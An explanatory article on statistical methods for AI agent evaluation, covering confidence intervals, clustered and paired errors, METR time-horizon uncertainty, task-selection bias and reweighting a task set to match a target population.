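NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the sampled tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the population they represent. The interval should be narrower for benchmark accuracy because the tasks are fixed, so the variance between them drops out of the formula, leaving only E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nK). In the GPT-5 example, with 30 tasks and six runs of each, the standard error is 0.022 for benchmark accuracy and 0.078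 for generalized accuracy.

A common mistake is to treat all 180 runs as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.037. That is less than half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and 1.7 times that for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions in their own data. With correct intervals for generalized accuracy, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models on their leaderboard.

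The relative size of the two parts of the variance depends on the kind of question. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of language models scored roughly 83% on average, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of an estimate of generalized accuracy relatively more for the logic questions than for the table questions.

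When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of the error in comparing them cancels out, because a draw of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores. An evaluator can therefore calculate the difference in scores on each task and find the standard error of the mean difference. By Miller's formula, this paired comparison halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

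When METR moved its tests to new software, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) to 78 minutes (interval 39 to 150). The intervals mostly overlap, but they include uncertainty about the draw of tasks, and both estimates used the same tasks. METR made a paired comparison of the scores, task by task, and found that o3 did significantly better under the old software.

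### Task families

The formula requires independent tasks. Results within a family, such as METR's crossword puzzles, tend to be correlated, so a second task from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one.

Suppose that every family contains m tasks, and that results on any two tasks in the same family have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean is then larger than the variance for independent tasks by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

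Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor contains m − 1 because each task has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds ρ. The families make no difference if ρ is 0, but a whole family gives only as much information as one task if ρ is 1.

METR says its current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, or nearly three per family. If all the families were the same size and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be about 1.9, and the 230 tasks would give as much information as about 120 independent ones. This is a rough estimate, because the real families have between 1 and 20 tasks and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

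Repeated runs can be treated the same way, with the runs on one task as the family. In Zhou and colleagues' data, ρ was 0.744 for the median model. With five runs per problem, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 ≈ 4, so an interval calculated without it is about half as wide as it should be.

Evaluators usually do not know ρ in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the effect of the families from the results themselves:

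SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (2/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

The sum covers every pair of tasks i and j in the same family, and ȳ is the mean pass rate. If both results in a pair are above average, or both below, the product is positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. DROP's questions therefore give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

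Later work has refined these methods. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested them on simulated results with a known success rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true rate too rarely on small task sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a broad prior distribution over the success rate and update it with the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the runs from the noise due to the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates clustered and paired intervals from ordinary evaluation results.

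### METR's intervals

METR estimates the time horizon from a curve fitted to an agent's results, so the formula for the standard error of a mean does not apply. Instead, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample. A computer draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. It then recalculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons form the confidence interval. Because the computer draws families first, related tasks tend to enter or drop out together, as they would if METR had thought of different families.

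METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published the horizon intervals from before and after. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns show each interval's upper end divided by its lower end.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |
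| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The estimate of an agent's time horizon depends most on tasks near the point where the agent starts to fail, so adding tasks narrows some intervals more than others. METR added 34% more tasks to its suite and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank by about 40%, while the one for GPT-5 stayed the same. If precision depended only on the total number of tasks, every interval would have narrowed by about 14% on a logarithmic scale. The suite still has too few tasks for models whose horizon lies near its upper end, so METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours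 are unreliable.

GPT-4's new estimate of 3.6 minutes lies below its entire old interval. This is surprising because METR's intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with a completely new set of tasks, and the old and new suites share many tasks. The software change may explain part of the shift. The new tasks also probably differ slightly in difficulty, which a bootstrap that only resamples the old tasks cannot account for.

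In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also examined how much its other choices matter. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the estimated human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR still considers the choice of tasks in the suite the largest source of uncertainty, as it often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction.

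A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. METR attributes the difference mainly to RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

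### Rare failures

If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a set, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator could be certain that the agent never fails. Bowyer and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. In this example, it runs from 84% to 100%.

The evaluator can also calculate which failure rates the result rules out. If the agent fails a share q of the population, and the evaluator draws n tasks independently and runs each once, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. When the agent passes every task, the 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, roughly 3/n. With 300 tasks and a failure rate of 1%, the probability is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so 300 passes in 300 tasks are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%. If the agent fails one task, the evaluator needs 473 tasks to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

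Repeated runs are a poor substitute for different tasks. Running 50 tasks six times each gives 300 results, as does running 300 tasks once. But if the agent always fails a particular 1% of the task population, a random draw of 50 tasks will include none of those tasks about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Large task families cause the same problem because their members tend to pass or fail together.

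The manager who needs a 98% chance of success before delegating a task would have to see the agent complete 149 different tasks of that kind without a failure. Even then, she would only know the agent's average success rate for that kind of task, and the agent could still fail at a few of them almost every time.

METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% time horizon. This agrees with the calculation above and is more than METR's entire suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

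### What finite tests can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. The answer depends on whether the evaluator wants to know an average or count every error.

An agent's average score is the easier quantity to estimate. Suppose the evaluator wants an estimate within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ. If she draws tasks independently from a single population, the number she needs grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of tasks. This holds however strange the agent's pattern of failures, because the agent has no influence over which tasks she draws.

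Evaluators often want results for several populations, such as the work of different companies. If m populations have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each separately, and the number of tasks grows in proportion to m. If they overlap, she can draw one shared pool of tasks and reweight the results for each population. The cost of sharing depends on a quantity that Wu and colleagues call the χ²-radius, written V. Write pₖ(z) for the probability of task z in population k and q(z) for its probability in the shared pool. For each population, the evaluator averages (pₖ(z)/q(z) − 1)² over the pool. V is the largest of these averages, when she has chosen the pool to make the largest as small as possible. The number of tasks needed is then at most proportional to

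(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

One company's work might be 80% programming and 20% website tasks, and another's the opposite. A pool with equal numbers of each task type gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.4, so V is (0.6² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.36. One pool can therefore serve both companies if it is about a third larger than either would need alone. If m populations do not overlap, V is m − 1 and sharing a pool saves no tasks.

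These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions: the agent stays the same throughout the test, the score lies between fixed limits, the draws are independent, and the evaluator knows how likely each task is in each population. Wu and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound on the number of tasks, but it applies only when no task is much rarer in the evaluator's pool than in any of the populations.

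A representative sample is less useful if the evaluator wants to certify that an agent gets every task in a huge family right, or nearly every one. Adding two numbers of 20 binary digits each, for example, gives about 1.1 trillion possible problems. Suppose a secret coin toss decides whether the agent solves all of them or fails on a block of 275,000 consecutive problems, at a random place in the list, and solves the rest. If the block exists, a million tests still have at least a 75% chance of missing it, and the evaluator then cannot tell whether the agent makes zero errors or 275,000. Choosing the tests cleverly does not help, because the correct answers do not indicate where the block is.

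Wu and colleagues' theorem generalizes this argument. It covers all functions that take n binary digits, return 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and can be computed by a circuit of limited size. If T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻², no method can use T tests to estimate the number of failures to within M, with a probability of at least 2/3, for every such function. The size limit does not help the evaluator, because a small circuit can check whether a number falls within a block.

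The theorem is consistent with the results about averages. If the evaluator draws a million addition problems at random and the agent solves them all, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three in a million. The hidden block contains only one problem in four million. A company whose problems resemble a random draw could safely ignore it. The block matters if the company's problems fall inside it, if somebody looks for inputs that make the agent fail, or if a single failure would be a disaster.

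It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to language models. Wu and colleagues prove it for circuits and only expect something similar for neural networks. They also give an example in which testing works very well. A parity function checks whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd. If the evaluator knows that an agent computes some parity function, a few random tests will almost certainly show whether it is the right one. A wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so its chance of passing 20 random tests is about one in a million. The evaluator can certify that the agent is perfect because she knows that an imperfect one would make frequent errors. She doesn't know this about a language model that she can only test from the outside.

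## What goes wrong when the task set is not representative

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which tasks are drawn and in the results of each run, but not for bias, the error that arises when some kinds of task are more likely than others to enter the task set. Bias stays the same size however many tasks the evaluator adds.

### The bias formula

Suppose that a population contains N tasks that all count equally, and write πⱼ for the inclusion probability of task j. Tasks with a high inclusion probability turn up more often, so the expected pass rate is approximately an average weighted by inclusion probability:

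Expected pass rate ≈ (π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … ) / (π₁ + π₂ + … ), over every task in the population.

Dividing the top and the bottom by N turns them into the average of π × p and the average of π, written π̄. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the top becomes π̄P + Cov(π, p), where P is the population average. Subtracting P from the whole expression leaves the bias:

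Bias = expected pass rate − P ≈ Cov(π, p) / π̄

The covariance is positive if the agent tends to do better on the tasks that are more likely to enter the set, and negative if it tends to do worse. The formula is exact if the evaluator fixes the number of tasks in advance. If the tasks have unequal weights, the formula still holds with πⱼ/wⱼ in place of πⱼ, provided the averages and the covariance use the weights too.

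Selecting tasks biases the pass rate only when the selection is related to whether the agent succeeds. If a company tests its agent only on tickets with even reference numbers, it leaves out half of its tickets, but the pass rate is unbiased as long as those tickets are no easier or harder than the rest. The company may get a worse estimate by leaving out only the 5% of tickets that nobody knows how to grade.

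### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of the tasks in a population are clean, with a clear goal and a result that is easy to check, and 40% are fuzzy. The agent's success probability is 0.8 on clean tasks and 0.3 on fuzzy ones. An evaluator assembles 100 tasks, of which 90 are clean:

| Kind of task | In the population | In the task set | Inclusion probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
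| Clean | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Fuzzy | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% | 0.3 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.60 in the population, 0.75 in the task set |

The true average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, but the evaluator will on average report 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, a bias of 0.15. The formula gives the same bias, since the covariance is 0.0015 and the mean inclusion probability is 0.01, and 0.0015 / 0.01 = 0.15.

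If the evaluator had only 20 tasks in the same proportions, a typical 95% interval would run from 56% to 94% and include the true value. With 1,000 tasks, it would run from about 72% to 78% and exclude the true value, because adding tasks in the same proportions does not reduce the bias. A simple random sample of just 11 tasks, with one run each, has a standard error of 0.148, which is about the size of that bias.

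### Messy tasks

Evaluators know that their filters favour clean tasks, but to estimate the bias they also need to know how much worse agents do on the tasks that the filters remove. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence within METR's suite. They listed 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and difficult for agents, such as irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, no way for the agent to check its answer, or an opponent who may exploit its errors. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score was the number of features recorded.

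Messy tasks also tend to be long, so the researchers compared the success rate on each HCAST task with the rate expected from its length alone. Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower relative to that expectation. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and expected success rates.

The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. If the success rate kept falling linearly as the number of features rose, it would be 47 percentage points lower on a task with 9 features than on a task of the same length with the average number. This is a guess, because the suite has no tasks with that many features.

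The 8-point figure may also be too high. The researchers chose features that seemed difficult for the models of the time, which would exaggerate the relation. They expect the relation to hold less well for much older or newer models.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task difficult for an agent. One HCAST task asks for a fact from somewhere in a collection of research documents. The researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed, whereas without the hint it searched more widely.

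### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even a perfectly representative set of tasks gives a misleading score if the rule for success is too lenient. On the same task, an agent can be much more likely to pass an automatic test than to satisfy a demanding reviewer. The bias formula doesn't account for this difference because it takes each success probability as given.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was good enough to be merged into the project without changes. Often the code worked as intended but lacked adequate tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

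METR cautions against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but even if they were independent, that result would be compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 18%.

A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers do not always agree about what to merge, so METR adjusted for noise in their decisions and found that they would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

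The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on their abilities. A company whose engineers send work back for correction could get more out of the same agents, though this would take the engineers' time. But a reader would be badly wrong to take a score of 60% to mean that the agent can finish 60% of such jobs unaided.

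Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change. When a benchmark reuses these tests, they may reject a correct solution that works differently. This error lowers scores, so an audit that removes only bad solutions that passed, or only good ones that failed, will shift the average.

### Other kinds of work

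The largest measured differences are between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate desktop programs and websites.

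This gap is easier to interpret as a difference in success rates. Where METR had only a benchmark's overall score, it assumed that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. Under that assumption, an agent that passes half of the software tasks of a certain length passes only 2% to 4% of the computer-use tasks of the same length. If a fifth of someone's work is computer use and the rest is software, the agent's average success rate on tasks of that length is about 41%, but a task set with no computer use would put it at 50%.

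These estimates are rough because many of the benchmarks lack measured human times and some of the horizons fall outside the benchmark's range of task lengths. The cause of the gap is also unclear. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but agents can read WebArena's pages as text, so clicking may not explain their poor results there. The benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that none of the nine benchmarks covers much of what managers or nurses do.

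A few tasks of one kind can have a similar effect within a single field. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7, when METR leaves out its public tasks, which are one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed each of four RE-Bench tasks in at least 86% of its runs, up from between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR's explanation is that RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on optimisation tasks in general. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. If METR's explanation is right, the two figures for Opus 4.6 describe different task populations. Twelve hours is the better estimate for someone whose long tasks include many optimisation problems, and seven hours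 is better for someone whose long tasks include none.

### Are scores too high?

Many people suspect that benchmark scores are generally too high because evaluators undersample fuzzy tasks. The argument depends on agents doing better on clean tasks, and there are two good reasons to expect this.

On a clean task, an agent can check its own progress and correct its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled without clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries.

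The other reason is that developers train their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for successes, which are scored automatically. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. METR therefore considers it hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance even slightly, because the evaluator would have to build more realistic environments than AI companies build for training.

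The bias may also grow with task length, because automatic grading probably filters out a larger share of long tasks. Suppose that 20% of short tasks and 60% of long tasks are fuzzy, and that the agent's success probabilities are still 0.8 on clean tasks and 0.3 on fuzzy ones. Its true average is then 0.70 on short tasks and 0.50 on long ones. A task set that is 90% clean at every length gives 0.75 for both, which overstates success by 5 points on short tasks and 25 points on long ones. It also hides the agent's worse performance on long tasks. If real work is like this, time horizons are most inflated for the best models, because their horizons depend on the longest tasks.

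But evaluators also select for difficulty, which lowers scores. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. In the worked example, suppose the agent always passes half of the clean tasks and has a success probability of 0.6 on the other half, so its average on clean tasks is still 0.8. If the evaluator drops every task the agent always passes and again assembles a set that is 90% clean, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. This is slightly below the true average of 0.60, even though the set contains far too few fuzzy tasks.

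The shortage of fuzzy tasks can raise a benchmark's scores, but selecting tasks for difficulty can lower them, so the shortage alone does not show that a score is too high. These two biases may change at different rates. The effect of selecting for difficulty fades as models improve, because tasks they once failed become easy. The shortage of fuzzy tasks remains until somebody finds an affordable way to grade them. A benchmark may therefore understate what models can do when it is new and overstate it a few years later.

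Agents' weaknesses on a particular type of unclear task may not last. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of the hidden-function tasks in METR's suite in every run, but Opus 4.6 passed it 83% of the time.

The argument's main weakness is that we don't know what share of long projects are fuzzy or how often AI systems succeed on fuzzy tasks. Most long projects are plausibly fuzzy, but measuring the share requires a survey of real work, and measuring the success rate requires human graders. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, but says it does not know how large the gap is.

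### Levels

Task selection most directly distorts the level of a score, such as a 75% pass rate or a 12-hour horizon. For software, the studies with human reviewers give a good reason to lower it. The rate at which an agent produces code that a maintainer would accept without changes is likely to be much lower than the pass rate, perhaps half.

Applying the same discount everywhere would be a mistake, because the factor of one half comes from three open-source projects, agents that are now old, and changes that had already passed the tests. A hospital or a law firm could not use it to adjust a score.

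Even a correction for real work depends on whose completion times the evaluator uses. On the issues from METR's own code repository, the models did worse than Kwa and colleagues would have predicted from the time the maintainers needed, but about as well as expected from the much longer time outside contractors needed. The results therefore suggest that the prediction overestimated the models' ability if "a one-hour task" means an hour for an insider, but not if it means an hour for a newcomer.

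### Rankings

A biased task set can still put agents in the right order. When an evaluator compares agents X and Y on the same tasks, the bias in the difference between their scores is

Cov(π, p(X) − p(Y)) / π̄

where p(X) and p(Y) are the two agents' success probabilities on each task. If X's lead over Y is about the same on the tasks that get in as on the tasks that don't, the bias cancels. If X is better only on clean tasks, the order can be wrong. In the worked example, let X be the original agent and let Y have a success probability of 0.7 on clean tasks and 0.6 on fuzzy ones. X leads on the task set by 75% to 69%, but Y leads in the population by 66% to 60%.

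The same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Across METR's original suite, the success rates of two models had an average correlation of about 0.7. Much of this correlation is due to task length, but a correlation of 0.38 remained after Kwa and colleagues adjusted for each model's expected success given the task's length.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its benchmark measures how well a model works in a team when a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers built 94 of the 240 tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. They tested 18 models, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 24 sets of scores.

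The 24 AI systems ranked almost identically on the adapted tasks and the tasks from real records. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.99). Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair, was 0.93, so about 10 of the 276 pairs were ordered differently. However, scores were 10.4 points lower on the adapted tasks (interval 6.2 to 14.4). The tasks from real records were therefore easier, contrary to what critics of benchmarks usually expect.

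This is good evidence that the source of a task can change its difficulty without changing which model does better. It is weaker evidence about fuzzy tasks, because the same team wrote all 240 tasks in the same format and a program checks every outcome. The researchers also scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, to separate teamwork from ability. The scores ranged from 19 to 82, and a high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among a few leading models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 at its default setting and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.5, and a correlation across the whole group cannot be used to tell which of them is better.

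The order of the models also changes when only one kind of problem is scored. Among models at their default settings, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored highest in negotiations with a stubborn teammate, with 53, although it came second to last overall. Claude Opus 5.5, fourth overall, scored 8. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing an agent to negotiate.

### Trends

A constant bias also cancels when an evaluator measures improvement over time. If a new model's success probability is 0.1 higher on both clean and fuzzy tasks, its average score rises by 10 points on both the task set and the population. If its success probability is 0.1 higher only on clean tasks, its average score rises by 9 points on the task set but only 6 in the population.

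METR regards the growth rate of time horizons as more reliable than any single horizon, partly because a sample of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. Predictions about the distant future also depend more on the growth rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, and if horizons double every 218 days, models reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

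There is some evidence that the bias stays constant over time, but it is limited. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks that take people less than an hour into a messier half and a less messy half, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both between January 2023 and May 2025. Horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software and about two years behind, but they grew at a similar rate. But Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its horizon, compared with two to six months in software and reasoning. Benchmark makers may also prefer fields where they expect rapid progress, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work.

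The choice of tasks and the way people estimate their length can also change the measured trend within software. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon nearly eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. The researchers suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks are too low. Annotators had put four of these at under 15 minutes, but METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating only the short tasks lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes progress look faster than it is.

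The maintainers' reviews raise a similar doubt about grading. According to daily.dev's summary of METR's 2026 study, the maintainer-judged quality of AI-written changes may be improving more slowly than benchmark scores suggest, although this finding is weaker than the one about levels. The messiness comparison can't resolve this doubt, because a program graded the tasks in both halves and none of them was as messy as writing a research paper.

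## Weighting a task set to match a target population

An evaluator who knows how her task set differs from the target population can correct for part of the difference. In the worked example of clean and fuzzy tasks, the agent's true average pass rate is 0.60, but a set of 90 clean and 10 fuzzy tasks gives an expected pass rate of 0.75 because it contains too few fuzzy tasks. She can either test more fuzzy tasks or give more weight to each of the ten.

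To count some tasks more heavily, she uses a weighted mean. If the result on tested task i is yᵢ and its weight is wᵢ, then

Weighted pass rate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and equal weights give the ordinary pass rate. The same formula works for other per-task results, including forecast scores.

### Three ways to match the mix

In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws a set number of tasks at random from each group, or stratum, so that the sample has the right mix before she runs any tests. In the worked example, a sample of 100 tasks would have 60 clean ones and 40 fuzzy ones. An ordinary random sample might by chance contain 50 or 70 clean tasks. Stratification removes this variation, which makes the estimate slightly more precise. With one run per task, the standard error is 0.042, compared with 0.049 for an ordinary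 random sample.

Copying the population's proportions is not always the best use of a budget. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, restates a classic rule from survey statistics, Neyman allocation, which makes the number of tasks from each group proportional to

qσ / √c

where q is the group's share of the population, σ is the standard deviation of results within the group, and c is the cost of testing one of its tasks. Suppose that a fuzzy task costs nine times as much as a clean one because a person has to grade it. The rule then recommends about four clean tasks for every fuzzy one. For slightly less than the cost of 60 clean and 40 fuzzy tasks, the evaluator can test 128 clean and 32 fuzzy ones. If she then weights the results, her standard error is 0.039 instead of 0.042.

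*CoEval* (2026) describes a system that builds stratified benchmarks automatically. It forms groups from combinations of attributes such as topic, difficulty and input length, guarantees each group the same minimum number of tasks, and reports how many tasks each group received. With 600 tasks and 30 groups, every group gets at least 20. The minimum ensures that rare cases are included but overrepresents them, so a plain average over the tasks does not estimate the population average.

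Post-stratification corrects the mix after testing. The evaluator sorts the results into groups and gives each task a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the task set. In the worked example, the weights are 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667 for a clean task and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a fuzzy one. The expected result is the true average:

(90 × 0.667 × 0.8 + 10 × 4 × 0.3) / 100 = (48 + 12) / 100 = 0.60

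*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles but produced no usable version of some prompts. Those prompts might have been harder or easier than the rest, so the paper grouped prompts by their average score across all its models and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each task a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the evaluator's selection method included it. In the worked example, a clean task had an inclusion probability of 1.5%, so it stands for about 67 tasks in the population. A fuzzy task had an inclusion probability of 0.25%, so it stands for 400. The ratio is one to six, as before, so both methods give the same result. But inverse-probability weighting can also handle selection rules unrelated to difficulty. If a company tests its agent on every ticket from its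 largest customers and a random 2% of the rest, the largest customers' tickets get a weight of 1 and the others get a weight of 50.

The method requires a known, nonzero inclusion probability for every task. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators ensure this by selecting tasks at random from the start. Once a system is in use, human graders often see a piece of its work because somebody complained or a reviewer happened to notice it. Nobody knows how likely a task is to be selected this way, and evaluators can't tell from the grades alone whether a correction for the selection has worked.

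### The loss of precision

Weighting removes the bias in the worked example, but it makes the result noisier. The ten fuzzy tasks now carry 40% of the total weight, so one lucky pass on a fuzzy task raises the score by four points instead of one.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of tasks. Suppose that the results are independent and all have the same variance, s². The variance of their weighted mean is s² × Σw² / (Σw)², where Σw is the sum of the weights and Σw² is the sum of their squares. An ordinary mean of m results has a variance of s²/m. The two variances are equal when

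m = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 90 × 0.667 + 10 × 4 = 100, and their squares add up to 90 × 0.444 + 10 × 16 = 200. The effective sample size is therefore 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 tasks give roughly the precision of 50. If the set had contained only two fuzzy tasks, each would have needed a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would have been 12.

*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide on CRAN, the main archive of R statistical software, gives an equivalent formula by survey statistician Leslie Kish. The design effect is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, plus 1. Here the mean and variance are both 1, so the design effect is 2.

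Kish's formula can make a good design look wasteful. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that the formula is meant for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency. The formula gives the design with 128 clean and 32 fuzzy tasks an effective sample size of 128 out of 160, but that design is more precise than the 60:40 design and costs slightly less.

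In the worked example, weighting raises the standard error from 0.041 to 0.063. It also removes the unweighted score's bias of 0.15, so the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, falls from about 0.16 to 0.06. But if the agent still passed 80% of clean tasks and its pass rate on fuzzy tasks were less than about 17 percentage points lower, the unweighted average of these 100 tasks would have the smaller error.

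An evaluator who knows the population mix in advance can avoid most of this loss by sampling to match it. Hait replayed recorded results from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, to count the comparisons needed to establish that the best model beat the second best. When the target weighted each subject by its number of questions, sampling in those proportions took a median of 25,485 comparisons, against 33,085 for sampling all subjects equally. When the target gave extra weight to scientific subjects, however, matching it took slightly more comparisons than equal sampling. That may be because Hait's procedure kept a separate confidence interval for every subject, and the best allocation for such a procedure differs from the target mix.

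### Where the population mix comes from

The weights of 0.667 and 4 are correct only if 40% of the tasks in the population are fuzzy. The evaluator cannot estimate this share from the task set, because the evaluator's own filters determined its mix. If the true share were 30%, the population average would be 0.65, and if it were 50%, the average would be 0.55. An evaluator who assumed 40% would report 0.60 in both cases.

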